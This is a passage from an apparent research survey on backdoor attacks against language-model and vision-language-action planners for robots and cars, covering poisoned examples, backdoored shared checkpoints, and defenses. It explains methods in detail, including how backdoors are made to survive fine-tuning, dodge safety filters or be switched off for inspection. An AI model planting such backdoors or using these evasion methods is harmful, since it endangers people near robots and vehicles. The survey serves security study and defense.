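| What the model must do | Reason falsely and choose a harmful action | Add a harmless-looking call to a correct program |
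| What the attacker controls | Examples and the trigger in the query | Examples, a hidden function and an object in view |
| Attack success rate | 5.6–48.4% in driving, 20% in household tasks | 82.5% in household tasks, 83.3% with a robot arm |

Jiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes planners more robust to in-context attacks. A fine-tuned planner has already learned its task from many correct solutions, so a few bad examples in the prompt have less influence on it than on a general model, which depends far more on those examples.

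Fine-tuning is a reasonable explanation for the planners' resistance to BadChain, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers ran BadChain only on the fine-tuned planners and compared the results with its published rates on general reasoning problems, so both the model and the task differed. Running BadChain on the same driving scenes before fine-tuning would have shown how much protection the training gives.

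The task probably matters a great deal. BadChain has to make the planner contradict the numbers it is given and pick the lane where a crash is closer. Under the contextual backdoor, the planner's programs look harmless and still follow the user's instruction, and neither the model's training nor its common sense gives it a reason to leave out a call for driving slowly. The dangerous decision comes later, in code that the model never receives.

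The household tests are the most comparable, since both use ProgPrompt's format in the same simulator. BadChain got the planner to put a knife on the bed 20% of the time, apparently in two of ten tasks, and reduced the share of ordinary tasks fully completed from 40% to 17%. The attack counted as successful only if the planner wrote several unrequested steps with a knife, while the test by Liu and colleagues required only one extra call. The refined wording explains only part of the difference, because ICLAttack used the same hidden function without that wording and still reached 62.5% on ProgPrompt.

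Neither study tested the contextual backdoor on a fine-tuned planner. It would plausibly work better there than BadChain, because the call is easy to copy, but worse than it did on a general model. If the fine-tuning data never contained the attacker's function, the planner might call only the functions it was trained on.

### Examples or weights

More capable models don't seem to be safer against poisoned examples. BadChain worked best on GPT-4, the strongest of the four models it was tested on. Among the three models that Liu and colleagues attacked, Gemini had the highest success rate, at 94.3%, and the highest false activation rate, at 19%. Liu and colleagues suspect that being good at learning from examples also makes a model more susceptible to poisoned ones. These models are several generations old. A current model might flag an unexplained function call, but it would be less likely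 to if the function's description fit the task.

An attacker who supplies the model has better options. BALD's word attack succeeded every time on the driving models where BadChain mostly failed. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models used for programming so that a trigger anywhere in the context makes them issue a tool call of the attacker's choice, which the surrounding software then executes. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. A short round of reinforcement learning afterward restored the skill the models had lost.

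In-context attacks are mainly useful to somebody who controls a robot's prompts but can't change its model. They are also easier to undo, because replacing the poisoned examples with clean ones removes the rule. The malicious function, however, stays on the robot until somebody deletes it. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of attacks on language models' reasoning, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that attacks through examples lose much of their effect when somebody checks the examples carefully.

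## Backdoors in shared checkpoints and pretrained robot models

Most robot developers download a checkpoint that another group has published and fine-tune it on recordings of their own robot. If the published weights contain a backdoor, every robot built on them could inherit it, even if its developers never handled poisoned data.

Most experiments on backdoors in shared checkpoints and pretrained robot models use vision-language-action models (VLAs). The attacker's main difficulty is that fine-tuning changes the weights and may erase the backdoor before the robot goes into use.

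### A few models behind many robots

OpenVLA, an early open vision-language-action (VLA) model, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Most laboratories couldn't repeat that training, but many can fine-tune the resulting model. For fine-tuning, LIBERO, a benchmark that simulates tabletop tasks for a robot arm, supplies only 50 demonstrations per task. Developers also fine-tune SpatialVLA, the π0 family from Physical Intelligence and the much smaller SmolVLA.

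An attacker can enter this chain by publishing a poisoned base model, by training a model for a customer who lacks the computers to do it, or by adding poisoned demonstrations to a dataset that others use for fine-tuning. Poisoning a dataset requires no access to the model, and it is at least plausible because laboratories pool robot recordings in public collections such as Open X-Embodiment. *FlipVLA* (2026) adds another method, planting the backdoor solely by flipping individual bits of the model.

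The attacks below are laboratory experiments in which researchers poisoned their own copies of the models. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a poisoned base model is a realistic threat because developers share and adapt base models, but it cites no case of a poisoned model in use. The experiments show what a poisoned checkpoint could do but don't measure how likely anyone is to encounter one.

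A backdoor in the weights is also harder to find than malicious code in a model's files. A scanner can look for suspicious code, but the weights of a backdoored model are just numbers that differ slightly from those of a clean one.

### Separating triggered from clean images

*BadVLA* (2025) presents the first backdoor attack designed for vision-language-action models (VLAs). The attacker fully controls training and treats the model as three parts: a perception part that turns images into numerical features, a backbone that processes them, and an action part that outputs movements.

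In the first stage, the attacker trains only the perception part. Write x for a clean input and x′ for the same input with the trigger. h(x) is the list of features that the model in training produces, and h₀(x) is the list from an untouched copy. Training minimizes

L = mean ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² − α · mean ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖².

The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were. The second pushes the features of triggered images away from those of clean images, and α sets how strongly. Before this stage, the features with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Afterward, the similarity was 0.21.

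In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations, so the backbone and the action part learn to handle only the features of clean images. When the trigger appears, they receive features unlike any from training, and the arm's movements gradually go wrong. The attacker never specifies a harmful movement, so the training data contain no wrong actions for a reviewer to find.

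A backdoored OpenVLA model failed every task in all four LIBERO suites (ten tasks each) when the image contained a block of pixels. Without the block, it completed 95.9% of its tasks, about one percentage point less than a clean model. A red mug and a red stick worked almost as well as triggers. The success rates are consistent with 60 trials per suite, so the small loss on clean tasks may be due to chance.

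Both terms of the loss were necessary. Removing the second reduced the attack's success rate to 1.2%, and removing the first reduced the model's clean performance to 74%.

*BadVLA* also reports that ordinary data poisoning doesn't work on VLAs. In its comparison, models trained on a mix of clean and poisoned samples completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. But several later attacks use ordinary poisoning and succeed. The comparison attack may have failed because it paired its trigger with random movements, which gave the model nothing consistent to learn. *ATAAT*, by Chen, Long and colleagues, instead attributes such failures to the normal task and the backdoor pulling the weights in conflicting directions during training.

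### Choosing what the robot does

A robot that drops a pan of hot oil at a moment an attacker chooses is more dangerous than one that simply fails at its task. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to open a robot's gripper as soon as a red patch appears in the camera image. They first published the attack as TabVLA, and other papers still use that name.

VLAs usually predict several movements at once, in a block called an action chunk. Training cuts each demonstration into overlapping chunks, so the same moment appears in several of them. If the attacker changed the gripper command at only one moment, the model would learn from some chunks to open the gripper and immediately close it again. Xu and colleagues therefore changed eight consecutive commands, the length of a full chunk.

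The gripper opened within 0.05 seconds in 98.7% to 99.8% of simulated trials, and the model kept at least 98.5% of a clean model's task success. The attack poisoned 0.31% of 432 demonstrations. That is one or two demonstrations, which an outsider could easily contribute to a public dataset.

DropVLA's visual patch works alone, and Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a trigger word, although the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the attack as requiring both at once. Words alone were unreliable at such low poisoning rates. *AttackVLA*, which shares several authors with *DropVLA*, found that words worked more often than visual triggers at a poisoning rate of 4%. A word opened the gripper 95% of the time on average over three models, compared with 88% for a visual trigger. Word triggers may need more poisoned examples.

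Other attacks change the robot's goal. GoBA, which Zhou, Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, uses physical objects as triggers to send the robot to the wrong object or destination. BackdoorVLA, which *AttackVLA* introduced, replaces the whole task with a sequence of movements the attacker recorded. In simulation, its trigger is a visible popcorn container combined with an odd word in the instruction.

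BackdoorVLA is harder to carry out than an attack that only has to cause a failure, because the robot must complete the attacker's task. On OpenVLA, it succeeded in every trial of one LIBERO suite but in only 19% of trials in LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. On SpatialVLA, it succeeded in 21% of LIBERO-10 trials, while the model completed 19% of its ordinary tasks there. The robot's existing skill apparently limits how often the attack can succeed.

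*AttackVLA* also tested these attacks on a real Franka arm with the model π0-fast. BackdoorVLA made the arm put a piece of fried chicken on a plate or in a rubbish can, depending on the version, in 50% of trials. The arm completed its normal task 60% of the time. The gripper attack succeeded in 20% of real trials, compared with 94% in simulation with its visual trigger. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a newer attack that takes over whole trajectories with a poisoning rate of 1%.

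### Small errors that add up within a chunk

Action chunks also allow a less conspicuous attack. While the arm carries out a chunk, it doesn't use new camera images to correct its path. Many VLAs also describe each movement relative to the previous position, so an error in one step shifts all the later ones. If δᵢ is the error that the attacker adds at step i, the total error after a chunk of K steps is

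E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_{K−1}.

An error of 1 millimeter per step adds up to 5 centimeters over 50 steps, which is enough to miss a cup.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, used this to make a robot narrowly miss its target. They poisoned only the last part of each movement, when the gripper is within 15 centimeters of the object. To avoid a sudden jerk that a safety filter could detect, they made the added movement grow along the curve

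S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³,

where τ runs from 0 at the start of the poisoned part to 1 at its end. S rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its average is one half.

The paper says this leaves the arm's extra speed at zero at both ends. That would be true if S described the arm's position, but the attack adds S to the movement in each step, which is a speed. The extra speed is therefore zero at the start and greatest at the end. If the normal movements resumed then, the arm would jerk. The attack was no stronger with the smooth curve than with a constant error, so the curve is useful only for avoiding detection.

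The attack needed one poisoned demonstration per task, or 2% of the demonstrations. At 1%, some tasks had none, and the attack's success rate dropped sharply. The trigger is a small red dot that appears in the image only when the gripper is close to the object. An attacker has to make the dot appear at the right moment, either with a physical object, which is difficult, or by altering the camera images, which requires access to them.

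In State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting pose as the trigger instead of camera input. They searched for the pose by making small random changes to the usual one, then repeatedly combining and altering those that scored best.

They also suggest a legitimate use, in which the owner of a dataset plants such a pose in it and later checks whether someone's robot has learned from the data.

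### Comparing the success rates

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Model and test | Attack success rate | Clean performance with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, pixel block | Any failure | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 98.3% | 95.9%, against about 97% |
| DropVLA (TabVLA), red patch | Gripper opens | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 98.7–99.8% | 98.5–99.2% of a clean model's rate |
| BackdoorVLA, object and word | Attacker's sequence of movements | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
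| BackdoorVLA, object and word | Attacker's sequence of movements | SpatialVLA, LIBERO | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, object and word | Attacker's sequence of movements | π0-fast, LIBERO | 48.2% | 75.5% |
| State Backdoor, starting pose | Any failure | Five models, real SO101 arm | Over 90% | No loss, according to Guo and colleagues |
| SilentDrift, red dot | Near miss, but any failure counts | VLA-Adapter, LIBERO | 93.2% | 95.3%, against 96.6% |
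| SilentDrift, red dot | Near miss, but any failure counts | π0, LIBERO | 92.7% | 92.4%, against 93.2% |

The attacks with the highest rates mostly have the easiest goals, so BackdoorVLA's 75% on OpenVLA is arguably a stronger result than BadVLA's 98%.

The papers also calculate success differently. *BadVLA* corrects for failures that have nothing to do with the trigger. Let s and s′ be the backdoored model's task success without and with the trigger, and c and c′ the same for a clean model. The attack success rate is then

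A = (1 − s′/c′) · (s/c),

with a maximum of 100%. The first factor is high if the trigger causes failures, and the second is low if the backdoor damages normal performance.

When *AttackVLA* reran BadVLA on three models, it counted every failed task as a successful attack. The attack success rates were all above 93%, but some of them are weak evidence that the backdoor worked. On LIBERO-10, the SpatialVLA models with BackdoorVLA's backdoors failed 77% to 86% of their tasks without any trigger. A model that weak would get a high attack success rate even if its backdoor did nothing, as *AttackVLA* points out.

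### Do backdoors survive fine-tuning?

*BadVLA* tests whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning on new tasks. A model backdoored on one LIBERO suite can't do the other suites' tasks until it is fine-tuned on them. After this fine-tuning, the attack success rate on the new tasks was between 71% and 100%. The backdoor may not have weakened even in the 71% case. That model completed only 70% of its tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for a clean model, and with those figures the formula gives 71% if the trigger still makes every task fail.

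Zhou and colleagues, however, found that BadVLA's backdoor had an average attack success rate of only 31.7% after they fine-tuned the backdoored OpenVLA models on clean data, as an ordinary user would. They then designed an attack, INFUSE, to survive this step by planting the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes.

To find these parts, the attacker fine-tunes a clean copy of the model on several tasks and compares each part before and after. Zhou and colleagues used three measures:

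- **Change in the weights.** This is the average of |θ′ − θ|, where θ is a weight before fine-tuning and θ′ is the same weight afterward.
- **Change in the weights that matter.** This is the same average, but each change counts more if the model's error is sensitive to that weight.
- **Change in behavior.** This measures how different the part's internal activity is for the same inputs. Weights can change without much effect on what a part does, or the reverse.

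They put the three measures on a common scale and averaged them. They added parts to the list, starting with the most stable, until the listed parts accounted for a set share of the total change.

The vision encoder, the language model, and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements and the part that reads the arm's joint positions. These stable parts make up most of a VLA, so the attacker still trains most of the model and mainly has to avoid changing the part that outputs movements.

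The attacker then freezes the unstable parts and trains the stable ones on clean and poisoned demonstrations. In the poisoned demonstrations, an object such as a blue mug is in view and the arm does something wrong. Zhou and colleagues recorded these as complete movements instead of altering single frames, so the paths looked physically plausible. They planted the backdoor using one large set of LIBERO tasks, and the simulated users fine-tuned on other tasks. For SpatialVLA, the users fine-tuned on a different dataset, Bridge, and the tests used another simulator, SimplerEnv.

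The table gives results after the users' fine-tuning. The last two columns are averages over the tasks in each test.

| Model and test | Attack success, BadVLA | Attack success, INFUSE | Clean performance with INFUSE | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 91.7% | 40.8% | 42.7% |
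| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% | 28.3% | 29.3% |

Two other attacks did even worse than BadVLA on OpenVLA. A simple image patch paired with a wrong action succeeded 7.8% of the time, and an attack adapted from work on adversarial patches succeeded 27.4% of the time. All three earlier attacks had been much more effective before the users' fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also weakened INFUSE somewhat. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the triggered arm's path moved partway back toward normal but was still clearly off.

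The real-arm result of 79.8% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the clean model completed only 29% of its tasks. With INFUSE, the arm succeeded 28% of the time without the mug and 5% with it. The drop is still large, but a user would be unlikely to deploy a robot that fails seven times out of ten, or to suspect a backdoor when it failed. As with BadVLA, any failure counted as a successful attack, so the test doesn't show how often the arm made the movements the attacker had trained.

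### Why INFUSE lasts

The best evidence for Zhou and colleagues' explanation is their comparison of the same kind of backdoor planted in different parts of OpenVLA.

| Parts that the attacker trained | Attack success after the user's fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only the unstable parts | 10.8% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Only the stable parts | 95.3% |

The difference between the last two rows is surprising because the attacker trains the stable parts in both. When the attacker also trains the action part, that part probably learns much of the backdoor, which the user's fine-tuning then overwrites. Freezing the action part forces the rest of the model to learn the whole backdoor.

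However, stability alone doesn't fully explain how well a backdoor lasts. On OpenVLA, BadVLA plants its backdoor in the layer between the vision encoder and the language model, one of the parts Zhou and colleagues found to be stable. By their reasoning, BadVLA should have lasted much better than it did in their tests.

One possible reason is that BadVLA only moves the features of triggered images and doesn't train the model to respond to them in any particular way. A fairly small change to the layer might be enough to return those features to the range the model normally handles. INFUSE trains the language model to link the trigger to specific wrong movements, which may take more fine-tuning to undo.

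The two papers' fine-tuning may also have differed. Zhou and colleagues say that BadVLA relies on an attacker who can influence how the user fine-tunes the model. BadVLA's training freezes the perception part in its second stage. If its survival test did the same, the layer with the backdoor couldn't change, so the backdoor would survive. An ordinary user has no reason to freeze that layer, so the 31.7% figure is probably closer to what would happen in practice.

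Whether INFUSE's backdoor survives also depends on how the user fine-tunes the model. The attacker has to guess which parts fine-tuning will leave unchanged, and a user who retrains the vision encoder and the language model might remove the backdoor. But for users who follow the standard recipe, the results are good evidence that fine-tuning on clean data doesn't by itself make a downloaded model safe.

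### Backdoors that an attacker can switch off

An inspection may expose a backdoor that activates whenever its trigger is present. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) trained SmolVLA to ignore the trigger when the instruction contains a certain tag. They also independently tested four earlier attacks by rerunning them on recordings of two tasks with a small SO-100 arm.

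Three of the attacks were built for the study. The first requires both an altered joint reading and a noise pattern in the image. The second requires the same altered joint reading and an activating tag at the end of the instruction, and a different tag switches it off. The third combines all of these. The poisoning rate was 20%, except for TabVLA and SilentDrift, where it was 2%, as in the original papers.

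| Attack | Success, cube sorting | Success, pick and place | False activation, sorting and pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 86% | 74% | 1%, 1% |
| BadVLA | 38% | 82% | 0%, 0% |
| TabVLA | 38% | 73% | 14%, 44% |
| SilentDrift | 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Joint reading and image | 79% | 43% | 0%, 0% |
| Joint reading and tag | 67% | 66% | 0%, 0% |
| Joint reading, image and tag | 71% | 63% | 0%, 0% |

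The earlier attacks mostly did worse than in their original papers. This may be partly because SmolVLA is a different model and partly because Syeda and Elmahallawy used a different measure. They compared single predictions on 100 stored camera frames with the attacker's intended action, and no robot or simulator carried out the movements. For example, TabVLA's false activation rate is probably high because opening the gripper is often the correct action.

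SilentDrift's 0% is especially doubtful because the main measure covers only the first movement of each chunk, while SilentDrift works by accumulating small errors over many steps. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that the model failed to learn the backdoor. But in a separate test, the trigger shifted the overall distribution of the model's movements by more than 30 times their detection threshold, so the model evidently responded to it in some way.

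The switch worked well. In the sorting task, the model made the attacker's movement in 67% of frames when given the second attack's altered joint reading and activating tag. Replacing that tag with the deactivating one reduced this to 0%, and 95% of the predicted movements were close to normal.

The backdoor doesn't activate without the first tag, but the attacker needs the second to correct a disturbance that the altered joint reading causes by itself. With the altered reading and no tag, the model never made the attacker's movement, but only 24% of its predictions were close to normal. An inspector who found the joint trigger without knowing either tag would therefore probably still notice that something was wrong.

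The trigger is also harder to use than the starting pose in State Backdoor. In these experiments, the model received the same false joint reading at every step, regardless of where the arm was. A technician can set an arm's starting pose by hand, but maintaining a false reading requires access to the robot's sensors or software. The attacker must also control the instruction, because ordinary phrases with the same meaning as the tags never activated the backdoor.

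By Syeda and Elmahallawy's count, models with their three backdoors completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks, about the same as models with the earlier attacks. Their claim of perfect clean-task performance refers to the share of clean frames without the attacker's movement. On OpenVLA, attack success was lower, between 24% and 55%, although the off switch still worked at least 97% of the time. For a demonstration on a real arm, the researchers scripted the movements instead of using a trained model.

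They also didn't fine-tune the backdoored models again on clean data. A switch that depends on two precise tags might well be more fragile than a simple backdoor, so it is unclear whether it would survive other developers adapting the checkpoint.

### What a driving model might inherit

Driving models depend on a similar supply chain, which includes general models such as Qwen2-VL and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. But *BadVLA* and *Inject Once Survive Later* used only robot arms in their tests of whether backdoors survive. Neither paper tested whether a backdoor planted in a general model affects a driving model built on it.

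BadVLMDriver provides the closest evidence on driving. Its backdoor, triggered by a football, almost disappeared after the model was retrained on clean images. That fits what happened to the older attacks on robot arms, but Ni and colleagues hadn't designed BadVLMDriver's backdoor to survive retraining. An attacker who used INFUSE's method on a driving model might create a backdoor that survives better.

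Many carmakers distill the large model into a smaller one for the car, a step the robot experiments lack. The smaller model starts with its own weights, so it has little opportunity to learn the backdoor if the trigger never appears in the scenes used for distillation. A backdoor with a rare trigger would therefore probably be lost, but a common trigger, such as a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, might appear often enough for the large model to pass the backdoor on.

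## Whether a triggered output becomes a physical action

Most attack success rates are measured on text answers or on paths planned from stored data. A machine moves as the attacker wants only if that output also gets through the software between the planner and the motors.

### Four conditions for motion

Suppose that the trigger is present. Four things must then happen:

- **S:** the trigger reaches the planner in a form it recognizes.
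- **F:** the backdoor fires, and the planner produces the target behavior.
- **C:** the output survives parsing and translation as a valid command.
- **M:** nothing downstream stops the command or changes it.

The probability of the attacker's movement is

P = P(S) · P(F | S) · P(C | S, F) · P(M | S, F, C),

where the bar means "given that". Multiplying success rates that researchers measured separately can give the wrong answer, because the stages affect each other.

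In triggered tests of BadDreamer, the attack on a driving world model, Shuai and colleagues found that the delivery rider vanished from the predicted frames 92.5% of the time and the planned path was unsafe 90.3% of the time. Both happened in 86.2% of tests, so the path was unsafe in 93% of the tests where the rider vanished (86.2 / 92.5). It was also unsafe in about 55% of the tests where the rider had not fully vanished, so some unsafe paths had another cause.

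In their survey of embodied-agent security, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting separate success rates for plans and physical outcomes. Dividing the physical rate by the plan rate gives a rough estimate of how often an attack that succeeds in the plan also succeeds physically. Few papers on planner backdoors report both rates.

Many harmful outputs fail the third condition, which Huang and colleagues call policy executability. The output has to be a series of valid commands that fit the robot's interface and physical limits. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), many jailbreaks produce programs that look harmful but cause no harm, because they call functions that don't exist, contain logic errors or require impossible movements. An attacker who plants a backdoor can avoid most of these failures by training the planner on commands that work.

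### Two ways to poison a ROS 2 robot

ROS 2 is a common framework for robot software in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Xie and Wei-Kocsis built a robot controller from three nodes. The first takes the user's command. The second passes it to a language model, which returns a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration as a command in JSON, a text format for named values. The third converts these values into a velocity message for the wheels.

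The researchers poisoned this system in two ways, both with the trigger "robot car". In *reasoning-level poisoning*, the model learned to answer in English with one of four movements, and to answer "turn left" when the trigger was present. The software then asked the model for the JSON command. In *structured-output poisoning*, the model learned to write the JSON command directly, with the values for a left turn when the trigger was present.

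| Stage, with the trigger present | Reasoning-level poisoning | Structured-output poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction | Wrong, but no rate given | None |
| JSON command | Usually what the user asked for, no rate given | Left turn |
| Robot's movement | Usually what the user asked for, no rate given | Left turn about 83% of the time |

The 83% success rate is an average over the four fine-tuned models. An attack counted as successful only if the user had asked for a different movement and the robot turned left, so the figure covers everything from the model's answer to the motion. With three of the models, the robot still responded in under a second, as it did before the poisoning, so a user would not notice a delay. The timing result excludes the fourth, a DeepSeek distillation, because its response times varied too much after fine-tuning.

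Xie and Wei-Kocsis ran the tests in Turtlesim, a very simple two-dimensional simulator, and on a small Yahboom robot car. They report that the attack carried over to the car but give neither a separate success rate for it nor the number of trials. They deliberately kept the software simple, with nothing after the language model to block a wrong turn. The attack might succeed less often on a robot with more safeguards.

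### Why the wrong English instruction got lost

The separate request for the JSON command gave the model a second chance to answer correctly. The poisoned training data had taught it to connect the trigger "robot car" with the English phrase "turn left", but not with the numbers for a left turn.

The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations. The backdoor may be tied to the format in which the model learned it, or the user's original command may outweigh the wrong instruction. Leaving the original command out of the second request would help to tell them apart. If the model then ordered a left turn, that would mean the user's command had protected the robot. A developer who passes on only the English instruction, perhaps to keep prompts short, might remove this protection without noticing.

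With structured-output poisoning, the translation step has nothing to correct, because the parser checks whether the command has the right format, and a left turn is a valid command. No later part of the software compares the command with what the user said.

The hidden rule in Obidov and colleagues' four-legged robots also specified the exact command to output. Their software began the JSON answer, so the model only had to complete it. This probably contributed to the attack's near-perfect success rate.

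### Driving models that make little use of their reasoning

Poisoned reasoning may also fail to affect the path in driving models that write an explanation before they output one. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the explanations of four such models and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras.

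For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as far. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning. Rewriting its decision moved the path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, an average shift of 2.1 meters at the end of the path, which could matter a great deal on a narrow street.

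AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes, even though editing the explanation had little effect. The text and path probably both follow from the same input. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may be due to the measure, which is based on the side where the path ends. A car that moves slightly to the right on a road that curves left would count as a mismatch.

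Other studies suggest the same. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA planned slightly better with the reasoning removed, although the changes were close to normal variation between runs. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) concludes that current driving models produce their reasoning in parallel with the path, so changing the reasoning text doesn't change the action.

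An attack that corrupts only the reasoning might therefore have little effect on how these cars drive. But none of these studies tested a backdoored model, and an attacker who controls the training data can also poison the paths in it. Because the model's text is only weakly linked to its actions, the model might give a sensible explanation for a dangerous path, which could help hide such a backdoor.

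### A second model that checks the command

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tested a defense in which a second language model, Llama-3-8B, checks whether the proposed JSON command matches the user's instruction. If it does, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the software blocks it and shows a warning. Smaller models with about 3 billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts, so the researchers did not use them.

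The check lowered the attack success rate from 83% to about 20%, while performance on clean commands stayed about the same. The paper doesn't explain why some attacks still got through. The second model may have sometimes misread the numbers, because a left turn and a right turn may differ only by a minus sign.

The check also raised the response time from under 1 second to 8 to 9 seconds. A small robot can stand still that long while it waits for its next command, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 111 to 125 meters. The increase is surprisingly large for adding a second model of similar size. The second model may have written a long analysis, or the computer may have had to swap the two models in and out of memory. If so, better engineering could remove much of the delay.

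A developer could exempt stop commands from the check, because delaying a stop is dangerous. However, this would also let through attacks that aim to cause a sudden stop, such as AgentPoison's.

The defense also needs a clear instruction to compare with the command. A left turn plainly contradicts "move forward," but a car that drives itself to an address gets no instruction about a gray bin in its lane. A second model would have to judge the scene instead, and it could make the same mistake as the planner if it relied on the same false description. Liu and colleagues warn that a checker from the same model family, or with a similar prompt, may also share the planner's weaknesses.

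### Limits on speed and distance

Fixed limits are faster to check. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) places a layer of ordinary software between language models and ROS 2. The layer rejects direct movement commands above a set speed and calls to functions not on an approved list. An optional guard blocks forward motion when an obstacle is within 35 centimeters, and a separate emergency stop works regardless of the model.

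Cardenas and colleagues did not test backdoors, but the turning limit they set for one wheeled robot, 1.5 radians per second, would happen to block Xie and Wei-Kocsis's malicious left turn, which has a speed of 1.57. The same limit would presumably block the robot's legitimate left turns too, and an attacker could easily choose a slower turn. Speed limits can make a wrong movement less dangerous, but they can't be used to detect that the user wanted to go somewhere else.

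### A worked example

Suppose Xie and Wei-Kocsis's robot took spoken commands and had a simple collision sensor. The two figures for these additions are assumptions, and the others come from the experiment.

| Condition | Without the second model | With the second model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition gets "robot car" right | 95% | 95% | Assumed |
| The backdoor fires and the robot can execute the command | 83% | 83% | Measured |
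| The second model approves the command | Not needed | 24% | Measured (20 / 83) |
| The collision sensor doesn't stop the robot | 90% | 90% | Assumed |
| **The robot turns left** | **71%** | **17%** | Product |

The measured 83% already includes the translation into JSON, so a separate factor for translation would count the same losses twice.

The condition that matters most varies by system. In the contextual backdoor's trial on a full-size vehicle, the vehicle hit the box in 8 of 10 runs and missed in the other two because the camera software didn't recognize the trigger object. Vision-language-action models output movements directly, so they have no separate translation step where the attack could fail.

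### Repeated decisions

A moving robot makes many decisions, and the backdoor may get several chances to fire. If it fires with probability p each time, independently, the probability that it fires at least once in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

StepTrigger's backdoor fired in 61 of 80 decisions based on data from the patch of stones. If the robot made three independent decisions while crossing the patch, the backdoor would have a 99% chance of firing at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because decisions a moment apart use similar sensor data and the backdoor is likely to fail in all of them together.

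Repeated decisions make the backdoor harder to hide, by the same calculation. The planner also chose the attacker's target in 1 of 80 clean samples. At that rate, it would have a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 50 ordinary decisions. A single case is weak evidence for the true rate, but even a small false activation rate per decision can add up over a day's work.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulated robot through whole rooms. The robot turned toward the cylinder that represented a person in runs where it crossed the patch and the planner kept receiving unusual pressure readings. But its route varied and it didn't always reach the patch, so they give no success rate for complete runs. An attacker who leaves a trigger in one place can't be sure the robot will go there.

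Motion can also make small errors worse. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors and similar noise to the text input of Alpamayo models, without any backdoor. On stored scenes, this disrupted the path in 34% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5, even though the researchers could try many variants of the text for each scene. In a simulator where the car's movement affected what it saw next, the rates were 72% and 48%, with only one random variant per step. The two tests define success differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but tests on stored scenes can understate an attack's effect as well as overstate it.

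### BackdoorAgent's persistence figures

Feng and colleagues built BackdoorAgent to follow a trigger through an agent's planning, memory and tool use. In their abstract, they report "trigger persistence" in GPT models of 43.58% for attacks on planning, 77.97% for attacks on memory and 60.28% for attacks on tools. The paper's results show that these figures are average attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They do not measure how often a trigger survived from one stage to the next.

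The three averages match the results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on the coding, question-answering and driving agents. They leave out a fourth agent, which browses the web. The last column is calculated from the two models' results on the driving agent alone.

| Stage attacked | Attacks included | Average over three agents | Driving agent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | 43.58% | 50.6% |
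| Memory | PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG, AgentPoison | 77.97% | 88.5% |
| Tool use | AdvAgent, DemonAgent | 60.28% | 81.2% |

The planning figure comes from a single attack, so it is weak evidence about planning attacks in general. The driving results also depend heavily on the model. BadChain succeeded more than 92% of the time on all five open-weight models but 14% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates show that a trigger planted at one stage can determine the agent's final behavior, but not where the unsuccessful attacks failed. For example, a poisoned memory may have had no effect on the plan, or it may have changed the plan at first before the planner corrected it. BackdoorAgent records the plan, the retrieved text and the tool's output at every step, so Feng and colleagues could have counted how many triggers persisted through each stage. Those counts would still not cover the final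 step to physical action, because the driving agent did not control a real vehicle.

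## How backdoors differ from jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers can make a robot do what they want without using a backdoor. They can talk it into a harmful act, hold up a misleading sign, or show its camera a pattern that confuses its vision. These attacks work on models that nobody has tampered with, so they call for different defenses than backdoors do.

### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an intact model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker usually disguises the request, for example as a scene in a film.

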